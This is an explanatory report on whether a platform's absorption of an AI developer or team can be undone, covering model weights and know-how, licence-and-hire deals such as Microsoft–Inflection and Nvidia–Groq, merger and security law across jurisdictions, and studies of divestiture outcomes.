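# Can the Integration of an AI Model or Team into a Platform Be Reversed?

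## What does a platform gain when it absorbs an AI company, and what would undoing it mean?

Platforms, meaning large technology companies whose products serve many users, often build up their AI by absorbing smaller firms that specialise in it. They can buy an AI developer, license its technology and hire its staff, or invest heavily in it and work alongside it. In each case, the developer's software, data and people begin to mix with the platform's own. If a competition regulator later objects, the usual remedy is divestiture, the ordered sale or spin-off of a business or of selected assets. Divestiture suits a factory better than a trained AI model, because the model is a file and the platform can keep a copy after handing it over.

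In 2026, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the two federal competition agencies to "block or reverse" any of a series of such deals that broke antitrust law. The Justice Department, one of those agencies, has been examining a licensing and hiring deal between the chipmaker Nvidia and the chip designer Groq. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a forced unwinding as unlikely. How much a regulator could reverse depends on what the deal transferred, and some of that is technical.

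### Weights, further training and distillation

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine what the model produces. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions. To set the weights, a developer has the model predict what comes next in a large body of text and adjusts them slightly after each error. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which the FTC staff convert to roughly 11 trillion words. The computing for such a run is expensive, but the resulting weights fit on an ordinary disk, since 500 billion weights at two bytes each take up one terabyte. Anyone with a copy and enough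 suitable chips can run the model.

Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts a trained model's weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples. The start-up Inflection used it to give its chatbot, Pi, a more emotionally attentive manner. The result is a derived model, which holds both old and new learning in the same weights.

Distillation can transfer some of one model's abilities to another without access to the first model's weights. An engineer asks the first model many questions, records its answers and trains the second model on them. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on those outputs.

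### Three routes by which capability moves

In an outright acquisition, the platform buys the company and everything it owns. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. DeepMind's former chief executive now runs Google DeepMind, whose team builds Google's Gemini models, so a separation today would split up Google's own AI work. Meta's purchase of Manus, which Chinese authorities ordered it to undo in 2026, was also an outright acquisition. According to Fortune's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025), the reported price was more than $2 billion, and Meta planned to put Manus's agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding, into its consumer and business products. Manus would keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website.

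US law requires companies to report large mergers before they close, but many purchases fall outside the rule. An earlier FTC study counted 616 such purchases by five technology companies between 2010 and 2019. A regulator acting on one of them is dealing with a completed merger, meaning the deal has closed and the buyer is in control.

After a licence-and-hire deal, the AI company still exists. The platform hires most of its key staff and pays to license its technology, but buys few or none of its shares. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls this a pracquisition because it is "practically an acquisition", while Siegel Singh (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls it a reverse-acquihire. Both say it is popular largely because it avoids merger review.

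Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection is unusually well documented because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued a public decision on it, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to license the same material to others. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims over the hiring. Microsoft enlarged an existing credit line and agreed to lend some of its new hires back to Inflection for a transition period. Hutchinson puts the price at about $650 million, with $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver.

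A platform that mainly wants an AI company's staff may still pay to license its technology. Hutchinson sees the fee mainly as compensation for investors who might otherwise sue. Microsoft told the CMA that the licence also let its new employees use what they knew without the risk of litigation. If so, a regulator that cancelled the licence would leave that knowledge at Microsoft and only make it riskier to use.

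A target can also be split between companies. In July 2025, Google hired the top staff of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and licensed some of its technology. Another start-up, Cognition, then agreed to buy the rest (Tech Brew, 2025). Reassembling Windsurf would require recovering parts of it from both companies.

Finally, a platform can invest heavily in a developer and hire some of its people. In June 2025, Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI, took a 49% stake and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The FTC staff studied three older partnerships, with publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. Several of these partnerships gave the investor access to the developer's intellectual property and training methods. In at least one, employees worked inside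 the partner company, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

Selling the shares would not, by itself, reverse any of these gains. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that Microsoft held an exclusive licence, with some exceptions, to OpenAI's intellectual property, a right separate from its stake. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said in 2023 that the company could continue the joint work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

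The routes overlap, and Hutchinson groups the Scale AI deal with the licence-and-hire cases. Nvidia's deal with the model developer Poolside has elements of both. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside uses to build models, offer jobs to 109 employees, and invest $1 billion in what remained of the company.

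### What changes hands

The assets in these deals behave very differently when someone tries to give them back.

| What moves | Can someone copy it? | Does the developer still have it after the deal? | Can an outsider check its return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No | Not after an acquisition; yes after a licence-and-hire deal; partly after an investment | Yes, from share registers and contracts |
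| Weights | Yes, exactly | Yes, if it keeps a copy | The developer's copy, yes; the absence of other copies, hardly |
| Code | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a copy | Whole files, yes; pieces rewritten into the platform's code, rarely |
| Training data | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a copy | The files, mostly; their effect on models already trained, no |
| User data | Yes | Usually, until the platform moves the accounts | Partly, from transfer logs |
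| Staff | No | Only those who stay | Yes, from employment records |
| Know-how | Yes, by teaching and shared work | Only as far as staff and good notes remain | No |
| Customers | No, though one customer can use both firms | Those who have not moved | Yes, from accounts, but each customer decides |

If a platform returns a model's weights to its developer, an inspector can easily confirm that the developer has received a working copy. To confirm that the platform kept nothing of the model, the inspector would have to search the platform's disks and backups and find out which other models its engineers had trained from that model or on its answers.

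Know-how, meaning what staff have learned, is harder still, and in some deals it is most of the value. The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive unless an expert team keeps developing the product. It concluded that a team with the relevant know-how could count as a business under merger control even without other assets. After its deal, Inflection still owned its models and chatbot but needed its former engineers on loan to help their replacements, which supports the CMA's reasoning. Hutchinson cites a similar sign from Google's $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, where people working on AI there said they did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed.

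Poolside is a counterexample, since its three founders stayed and the $6 billion licence covered a working system for building models. The code may account for more of the value in that deal. A regulator would have to determine for each deal whether what is worth recovering is the files or the people.

A developer's access to computing power may depend on the platform too. In the partnerships that FTC staff examined, developers received discounted computing and committed to spending much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. A developer that regained its independence might therefore still rent computing power from the platform it had left.

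### Four things that "undoing" can mean

*Returning ownership* means that the shares, or the legal title to the assets, pass to the former owners or a new buyer. *Separating operations* means that the two businesses stop sharing managers, staff, computer systems and data. *Restoring a working independent developer* means that the developer can train its next model, sell it and pay its bills without the platform's help. *Removing the gained capability from the acquirer* means that the platform can no longer do what the deal enabled it to do.

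A platform can return all of its ownership of an AI company and still keep everything else it gained, because only one party at a time can hold a share, but both can hold a file or know a method. The Inflection deal is an extreme case. Ownership of Inflection never passed to Microsoft, so there was none to return, yet the CMA found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's capability to develop models and chatbots. Conversely, a platform could destroy every model it gained without restoring anything to the developer.

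A company can also survive such a deal without being restored to what it was. Microsoft argued that Inflection still controlled its products and their future. By then Inflection had a new chief executive and had turned towards business customers, and in August 2024 it announced limits on free use of Pi to save computing resources. Groq also survived its deal, in which Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence and top engineers. According to Dina, investors valued the continuing company at $3.5 billion in August 2026. The two figures date from different months and measure different things, but the gap suggests that much of what Nvidia wanted had already left the company.

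Regulators differ in which of the four they need. A competition authority cares most about having a working rival. The CMA examined whether the deal had removed Inflection as a competitive constraint on Microsoft. It found that Inflection had put little pressure on anyone and cleared the deal, so it never had to design a remedy. A privacy regulator that finds a company trained a model on data it had no right to use will want the data and the model removed from that company, and has no particular stake in whether an independent developer survives.

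National security officials tend to look first at who owns and controls the business. Meta addressed that concern by promising that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would stop operating in China. However, changing the owner does not address officials' concerns if they are worried that technology has left the country. If a safety regulator considers a model dangerous, even removing it from the platform is not enough, because the developer could keep running it.

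### An invented example: one deal at three dates

Alder is an imaginary developer with 50 employees and one model, which reads contracts for 300 law firms. A platform buys it outright.

At closing, Alder's staff work in their own office, the weights sit on servers that Alder rents, and the law firms log in to Alder's own product. The platform's engineers saw test results and some design documents during the negotiations but have copied nothing. All four kinds of undoing are still possible, though none can erase what those engineers remember.

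Three months later, the platform has copied the weights to its own data centre and trained them further on its users' documents. Twenty of Alder's engineers have joined platform teams, four have left for other firms, and 26 remain in the old office. The platform can still return the shares. Alder can separate its operations once it replaces the payroll and login systems it now borrows, and it can probably recover as a business if enough of the twenty come back. The platform can delete the weights and the derived model, but not what the twenty have told their new colleagues about how Alder chose its data and which experiments failed.

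After twelve months, the platform has closed Alder's product and moved the law firms to its own assistant. It has trained the assistant's main model partly on two million answers from Alder's model. Ten of the original staff still work as a group, 25 work in eight different teams, and 15 have gone elsewhere. A buyer of Alder's shares would get Alder's name, some old code and model weights that are a year out of date.

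| Kind of undoing | At closing | At three months | At twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning ownership | Possible | Possible | Possible, but of a shell |
| Separating operations | Easy | Possible, with some rebuilding | Little remains to separate |
| Restoring a working developer | Possible; it still works | Plausible, if staff return | Close to founding a new company |
| Removing the capability | Nearly complete | Files yes, know-how no | Only by scrapping and retraining the main model, and know-how stays |

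A licence-and-hire deal would change the first column. If the platform had hired 45 of the 50 staff and licensed the model, it would have no shares to give back and the two companies would already be legally separate, but the platform would have held the weights from the first day. Alder's recovery would immediately depend on whether the remaining five could rebuild a team or the 45 wanted to come back.

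## Who can order a completed deal undone?

Governments can challenge a completed deal under competition law, which protects rivalry between firms, or national-security law, which protects sensitive technology, data and infrastructure. The powers differ in who can order a deal undone, how long after closing they can do so, and what counts as a deal. The last difference matters for AI because companies in the industry often acquire technology and staff through licences and job offers.

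### Competition law in the United States

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, bans any purchase of stock or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The ban applies to closed deals as well as planned ones, with no time limit. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company DuPont over General Motors shares it had bought about thirty years before the government sued.

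The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue to undo a completed deal. *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022), a note the US government wrote for the OECD, calls a complete unwinding the typical remedy. Once the government has proved a violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. A merged company may still lose even if it shows that it has done no harm so far, because it may be behaving well only while it expects a lawsuit.

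The Justice Department has to ask a federal judge to order a completed deal undone. The FTC could also hold an in-house trial and issue its own order, which the company could appeal. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the agency under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now challenges mergers only in federal court, so a judge has to agree from the start.

For decades, most American merger cases concerned deals that had already closed. The government won many of them but then struggled to separate the businesses. Its case against El Paso Natural Gas lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court eight times before the company gave up what it had bought. Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large purchases in advance and wait while the agencies examine them. The size threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026, according to the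 law firm Torys (2026). *Merger Breakups* (Patel, 2020) explains that acting early matters because it is hard to design a remedy that works once two firms have combined their assets and operations.

When the agencies let a reported deal through, they are not approving it, and the 1976 Act leaves them free to sue later. In 2017 the Justice Department sued the manufacturer Parker-Hannifin over a deal it had let through, after other companies complained, and Parker-Hannifin settled by agreeing to a divestiture. Such reversals are rare. The US note cites Patel's count of at least four challenges since 2001 to mergers that had already gone through review. Patel wants more of these challenges, but warns that if no deal is ever final, companies will hesitate to integrate what they buy or to attempt mergers that would benefit customers.

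### Competition law in the EU and the UK

The EU relies much more on stopping a deal before it closes. Under the Merger Regulation of the European Union (2004), companies may not carry out a large merger until the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved it. Article 8(4) lets the Commission undo a merger that companies have already carried out if it has prohibited the merger, or if they have broken a condition without which it would have done so. The Commission can order them to dissolve the merger or sell everything they acquired, "so as to restore the situation prevailing prior to the implementation". It doesn't need a court's permission, but the companies can challenge the order in court afterwards.

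Article 8(4) sets no deadline for ordering a merger undone, but the prohibition that usually precedes such an order has one. The Commission has 25 working days for a first examination of a reported merger, or 35 in some cases. An in-depth investigation adds 90 working days, which extensions can bring to 125. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger legally counts as approved. The Commission can revoke an approval that companies obtained with false information and decide again without those time limits. *EU competition law in a nutshell*, by Koevski, Tusevska and Spasevski, cites Commission statistics from 2024 listing 33 prohibitions and only six Article 8(4) decisions.

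Companies in the UK do not have to report a merger to the CMA, so the authority often first examines a merger after it has closed. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it has four months to refer a completed merger for in-depth investigation. The period starts when the merger closes or when the material facts come to light, whichever is later, so companies cannot avoid an investigation by keeping the merger quiet for four months. The merger must also be large enough, measured by UK turnover or the companies' share of supply. If the investigation finds a substantial lessening of competition, the CMA can order a sale itself.

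### National-security review

National-security officials need no evidence that a deal harms competition. In the United States, an interdepartmental committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign investment in American businesses. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a 2018 law extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review a closed deal that nobody reported, however old, and the president can order the buyer to sell. The review and investigation normally take up to 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide. This process does not apply when an American platform absorbs an American developer.

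The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer needs approval before taking a large stake in a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, and a deal closed without that approval is void. Ministers can call in other deals for review for up to five years after closing, but must act within six months of learning about them. The Act also covers assets such as designs and techniques, so it can apply to a licence alone. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

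China's 2021 rules require foreign investors to file before taking control of a business in an important field, including internet services and "key technologies". An investor with less than half the shares counts as having control if it can materially influence the target's decisions, personnel, finances or technology. A review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. They can then order the parties to sell shares or assets, or to restore the position they were in before the deal.

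The office that runs these reviews can call in deals that nobody filed. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, the first time it had used the rules against a closed deal, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). China's competition authority can also call in unreported deals, but to unwind this one it would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons. The security office's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

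| Power | Who gives the order | Time limit for a closed deal |
|---|---|---|
| US, Clayton Act section 7 | Usually a federal court | None |
| EU, Article 8(4) | European Commission | None for the order; working-day limits for the prohibition before it |
| UK, Enterprise Act | CMA | Four months to refer the deal for investigation |
| US, CFIUS review | The president | None if nobody reported the deal |
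| UK, National Security and Investment Act | A government minister | Generally five years, and six months from learning of the deal |
| China, security review | Office within the state planning agency | Limits on each stage once a review begins |

### Do these powers reach licence-and-hire deals?

The clearest answer so far comes from the UK. In its 2024 review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the Enterprise Act defines as all or part of a business's activities. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets". If a buyer gets no more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market, it has acquired bare assets, and merger control does not apply.

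Microsoft argued that it had hired Inflection's employees through ordinary competition for workers. It said they had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs, and that some employees had stayed or gone to other companies. It added that Inflection's consumer and business products formed a single business, which Microsoft had not continued.

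The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by buying the same assets separately, and that the extra value came from those assets having been used together before. The core team had moved together, with access to the intellectual property it had been using, and could continue its plans for consumer AI products inside Microsoft. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to support this conclusion. The licence strengthened the conclusion, and Microsoft's access to computing clusters was not necessary to it.

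That reasoning could apply to many AI deals, but the case also had to pass the size test, and there the CMA relied on Microsoft's link to OpenAI. It counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. On that basis it put the combined share of UK visits to chatbots above 25%, with Inflection adding no more than five percentage points. If a buyer without a popular chatbot had hired the same team, the deal might not have met the test. Since January 2025 the CMA has also had a test for very large buyers that does not require the two companies to sell the same thing.

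However, a close partnership with a platform is not enough to count as a merger. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under the Enterprise Act, as Ticker (2025) reported. The CMA had dated Microsoft's influence to an investment in 2019, long before the four-month window.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, could not review the Inflection deal, although it agreed with the CMA about the deal's nature. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the hiring and the licence together a de facto takeover. The price exceeded the €400 million threshold above which German law allows review of a target with little revenue. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and too few Germans used Inflection's chatbot. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt,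 has since suggested lowering the threshold to €300 million and considering a target's possible future activities, according to LexBlog.

The European Commission took the same view of the deal and could not act on it either. It considered that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. But it noted, in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), that the deal fell below the EU's notification thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024). On 18 September 2024 the Commission announced that it would take no decision. Two weeks earlier the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about cancer tests, that member states could not send the Commission deals they had no power to review themselves.

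American law fits these deals less easily. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* points out that the duty to report applies only when a buyer acquires voting shares or assets. Section 7 of the Clayton Act also concerns stock and assets. Stanciuc notes that antitrust law generally looks for a change of control, which a non-exclusive licence does not cause. The government would have to persuade a court that a licence and a round of hiring amounted to a merger. It could also use section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 1 does not require an acquisition, but the government would have to show that the agreement itself did the harm.

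US officials have taken a growing interest in the question but have not settled it. By May 2025, according to press reports, the Justice Department was asking whether Google had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid review. Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that in January 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the agency could examine talent deals even without a filing. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reports that the next day FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine these deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review.

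These deals raise two complaints, which require different evidence. The first is that a company failed to file a required report of the deal. The second, which WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes separately, is that hiring away a young rival's staff destroys the rival's ability to compete, whether or not the deal was properly reported. Only the second complaint gives the government a clear reason to want the deal undone.

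Ferguson also said that no single rule determines when hiring becomes a reportable acquisition, and that the FTC might issue guidance. In February, the law firm Mintz found little guidance or litigation on such AI deals (*AI Acquihires Under Fire*, 2026). In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

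The most prominent US investigation concerns Nvidia's deal with Groq. The Justice Department opened it soon after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, below the $20 billion in other reports. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. A stronger legal defence is that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The government could fine Nvidia if it finds wrongdoing, but a fine would leave the engineers and the licence with Nvidia.

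### When the order to undo is itself unlawful

A court can take years to decide whether an authority had the right to break up a deal, and by then the companies may have complied. The EU has two well-known cases.

Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, had bought nearly all the shares of Legrand, another French maker, when the European Commission prohibited their merger in October 2001. The purchase was lawful because EU rules let a buyer complete a public bid before approval as long as it does not vote the shares freely. In January 2002 the Commission ordered Schneider to separate from Legrand. In October 2002 the EU's lower court annulled both decisions, finding errors in the economic analysis and ruling that Schneider had not had a fair chance to answer one of the main objections.

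Schneider's court victory did not clear the merger, because the Commission must examine a deal again under current market conditions when a court annuls its decision. The Commission reopened the case, and in December 2002 Schneider completed the sale of Legrand to the investors Wendel and KKR that it had arranged before the judgment. Schneider then sued the Commission for about €1.66 billion. In 2007 the lower court held the Commission liable for part of the loss on the sale. In 2009 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that finding, reasoning that Schneider had itself chosen to complete the sale. Schneider could recover only its costs in the reopened review.

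The other case began in September 2020, when the gene-sequencing company Illumina announced that it would buy Grail, a US developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no revenue, so the deal fell below every European threshold for review. The Commission nevertheless invited member states to refer the deal to it, and France and five other countries did. Illumina closed the deal in August 2021, while the Commission was still investigating.

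The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) records what followed. In October 2021 the Commission ordered Illumina to run Grail separately. It prohibited the merger in September 2022, fined Illumina about €432 million in July 2023 for closing the deal early, and in October 2023 ordered it to dispose of Grail as a working business. Illumina spun Grail off as a listed company on 24 June 2024, keeping 14.5% of the shares.

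Ten weeks later the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), explains that companies must be able to tell easily whether an authority will review their deal. National authorities therefore could not refer a deal to the Commission if they had no power to examine it under their own law. The Commission withdrew all its decisions three days after the ruling. Illumina did not get Grail back, although it announced that it no longer had to pay the fine (Illumina, 2024).

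Besides the European order, Illumina faced an FTC order to give up Grail. A US appeals court set the FTC order aside because the agency had applied the wrong legal standard, but the court found substantial evidence behind the agency's concerns and left it free to try again. Illumina decided to divest after that ruling, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize*. This makes it hard to say how much of the separation resulted from the unlawful European order, which would also complicate any claim for the losses. In April 2026 Grail, the acquired company, sued the Commission. MLex's *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal* puts the claim at €33 million plus interest.

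The ruling narrowed the EU's power to review purchases of AI start-ups, many of which have valuable staff and little revenue. A country can still refer a small deal to the Commission if its own law lets it call in such deals for review. Italy did so in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, and the Commission cleared the deal.

### Having the power and carrying it out

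If dissolving a merger would not bring back the earlier situation, Article 8(4) lets the Commission take any other suitable measure to restore it "as far as possible". American officials likewise accept that a remedy must take account of assets that have deteriorated since closing. Patel argues that an agency should challenge a merger it once let through only if it reasonably believes that some remedy would correct the harm.

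Illumina could comply with the Commission's order because Grail was still a separate business. The Commission had required Illumina to keep Grail apart, preserve its viability and limit the exchange of confidential information, so Illumina could still list it on the stock exchange nearly three years after closing. The CMA ruled on Inflection less than six months after the deal, but by then Microsoft had told the CMA that the former Inflection staff worked exclusively on Microsoft's own AI projects. If the CMA had found harm to competition, it could have ordered Microsoft to give up the licence, but it could not have ordered the engineers to work for Inflection again.

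## How often has undoing a completed merger worked?

Estimates of how often attempts to undo mergers succeed range from about a quarter to more than three quarters, partly because researchers define success differently. Nearly all the evidence is American, and much of it comes from industries such as food retailing, health care and manufacturing.

### Forty-eight American cases

*Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2025) covers all 48 actions that the US competition agencies took against completed mergers between 2001 and 2023. It records what prompted each action, what remedy the agency obtained, and whether the divested assets were still in the market two to four years later.

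In 44% of cases, the assets had not survived. The success rate is at most 56%, because whether the surviving assets had restored competition could not be assessed.

If the 44% is a share of all 48 cases, it represents 21 of them. But some of the 48 ended with only behavioural remedies, meaning rules about how the merged company must act, and involved no sale. If the 44% is a share of the divestitures alone, it represents fewer than 21 cases. According to the abstract, divested assets survive in "barely half of cases", which is consistent with either reading.

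Only two of the 48 cases ended with a purely structural remedy, such as a divestiture with no further conditions. Kwoka and Valletti found that most cases ended with a hybrid remedy, which combines structural changes with rules of conduct, so the agencies may have broken up more than two mergers. Rules of conduct can help a divestiture work, for instance by requiring the seller to run the divested business's computer systems until the buyer can take over. Agencies that waited longer to act were more likely to settle for rules of conduct alone.

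Kwoka and Valletti report that divested assets were more likely to stay in the market if the agency acted quickly after the merger, if the buyer was an independent third party rather than the original owner or a start-up, and if the companies had notified the merger in advance. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of these conditions. Notification may matter mainly because the agency knows about the deal from the start and can act sooner.

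### The FTC's studies of its own orders

The FTC has twice studied how well its merger remedies worked. The first study, published in 1999, covered 35 orders from 1990 to 1994 and is widely cited for a success rate of 75%. Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antitrust on Aisle Five* that the FTC counted a divestiture as successful if the buyer was still operating in the relevant market. Kwoka (2018) points out that the study did not evaluate competitive effects. A buyer that stayed in business without putting any pressure on the merged company would therefore have counted as a success.

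According to the FTC, the study still led it to require more often that companies name a buyer before it accepted a settlement, to cut the time allowed for later sales to six months, and to appoint independent monitors more often.

The second study, published in 2017, used a more demanding test. The FTC examined 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, 50 of them through case studies. For these, staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and required significant competitors to hand over seven years of sales data. They rated a remedy a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two to three years, and a qualified success if the return took longer. Overall, 69% of divestitures were successes and another 14% were qualified successes.

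The results were different for mergers that had already closed when the FTC obtained its remedy:

| Staff's rating | Merger already closed | Merger not yet closed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 26% | 75% |
| Qualified success | 52% | 6% |
| Failure | 22% | 19% |

The failure rates are almost the same, but the time to success differs greatly, partly because of the definitions. Before a merger closes, a remedy only has to preserve existing competition, while after closing it has to restore competition that the merger may have ended months or years earlier. The two firms may also have changed a great deal since. FTC staff pointed to assets the companies had already combined and employees they had already integrated.

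The figures for closed mergers also rest on very few cases, about eight orders involving nine buyers. Three of the nine buyers (33%) failed, so the 22% in the table must be a share of something else, probably product markets, since one order can cover several. Even if the nine buyers were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The study supports the view that restoring competition takes longer after closing, but it can't show how often such attempts fail.

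Every buyer that acquired an ongoing business, with its staff, customers and operations in place, maintained or restored competition. Buyers of selected assets, such as a product line without the organisation around it, usually did too. They did better if they already ran similar operations and knew the customers. Some buyers had trouble taking over accounting, personnel and computer systems, which were more complicated than the buyer, the seller or the FTC had expected.

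The FTC was evaluating its own work in both studies. Buyers also often did not tell the agency or its monitor about problems as they arose, even though staff had asked them to.

### The record before 1976

Most American merger cases before 1976 concerned deals that had already closed, so studies from that period are more informative about completed mergers than most later research. The outcomes they report are also much worse.

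Elzinga (1967), in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*, examined 39 cases using files from the FTC and the Justice Department. Elzinga judged relief by whether the divested firm was viable and independent of its former owner, and rated it successful in six cases, sufficient in four, deficient in eight and unsuccessful in 21. After also considering how long the relief had taken, Elzinga rated it unsuccessful in more than three quarters of the cases.

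The obstacles Elzinga identified included physically restoring a firm after another had absorbed it, deciding which parts to divest, and finding a suitable buyer. But some of the failures were avoidable, because the government often accepted orders restricting a company's marketing when it could have sought a divestiture. Elzinga found those orders ineffective and hard to enforce.

Kouliavtsev (2003), in *Some Empirical Evidence on the Effectiveness of Antimerger Relief*, reviews this work along with two later studies that also found relief unsuccessful in most cases. The problems included partial divestitures, weak conduct orders and poor monitoring. A modern agency could avoid some of these mistakes, so Elzinga's failure rate probably overstates how often relief would fail today. Kouliavtsev also notes that current or former agency staff had carried out all the existing studies of this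 kind, so these unfavorable findings came from insiders.

### What happened to divested supermarkets

Dong and colleagues used much more data to study what happens to divested businesses. Since 1990 the FTC has ordered companies to divest more than 600 supermarkets, mostly as a condition of allowing a larger merger. Few of these stores came from unwinding a completed merger, so the study is about divestitures in general.

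The researchers found 448 of 601 divested stores in government employment records. They compared each one with the ten nearest chain stores of similar age and size outside its immediate area, since the divestiture might have affected stores within that area. They excluded comparison stores from the same period that belonged to firms involved in the mergers.

Over five years, employment at the divested stores was on average 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. This was partly because closures were 17 percentage points more common than among the comparison stores. The stores that stayed open also employed 17% fewer people. More recent divestitures did no better, with an average fall of 35%, compared with 28% for earlier ones.

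Detailed financial records from several supermarket mergers suggest two causes. The merging companies tended to sell weak stores, which had lower sales and profit margins than nearby stores they kept, and they sold some of these to weak buyers. In one divestiture with several buyers, stores that went to smaller buyers still had sales 33% to 36% lower a decade later, while sales rose at stores that went to larger buyers. The cost of remodelling a store was too small relative to its annual sales to explain the decline.

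The regulator sets the goal, but the merged company usually proposes both the assets to sell and the buyer, and it knows far more about the assets than the regulator does. It will have to compete with the business it sells, so it has a reason to propose weak assets or a weak buyer.

Falling employment does not prove that shoppers paid more. Dong and colleagues cite studies of individual industries, including airlines, beer and tobacco, which generally found that divestitures preserved competition. But a study of generic drugs found fewer competitors two to four years after a divestiture than in comparable markets. Prices were also 2% to 6% higher, although the difference was not statistically significant.

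### The case that break-ups are practical

Kwoka and Valletti were more optimistic in *Unscrambling the eggs* (2021). They criticised the habit of dismissing break-ups by comparing a completed merger to scrambled eggs. They argued that a break-up only has to be better than the realistic alternatives, even if it is expensive and imperfect. Those alternatives are usually doing nothing or writing rules that the company has every reason to evade.

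Kwoka and Valletti drew their evidence partly from competition cases. A legal database listed 47 US enforcement actions against completed mergers since 2006, about three a year. Authorities had also broken up dominant companies and regulated utilities, including the telephone company AT&T, which had to reassign a million employees within two years. Kwoka and Valletti knew of no case in which an authority had tried to break up a dominant firm and found it impossible.

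They also pointed out that companies often break themselves up. A survey of 86 of the 100 largest American companies counted 2,307 mergers and acquisitions in the 1990s and 1,611 divestitures. The consultancy Bain looked at about 40 large divestitures and found that the process typically took 12 to 18 months and cost about 1% of revenue.

Kwoka and Valletti recommend separating a merged company along its "fault lines", the boundaries between distinct businesses that often remain visible after a merger. If integration has blurred them, they would have the authority order the company to hand over enough assets and licences to create a competitor as strong as the one it bought, even if that means giving up more than it acquired. They accept that separation is harder when two firms merged to combine the same activity. They do not recommend splitting the core service of a dominant technology platform,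 because the forces that produced one dominant firm would probably do so again.

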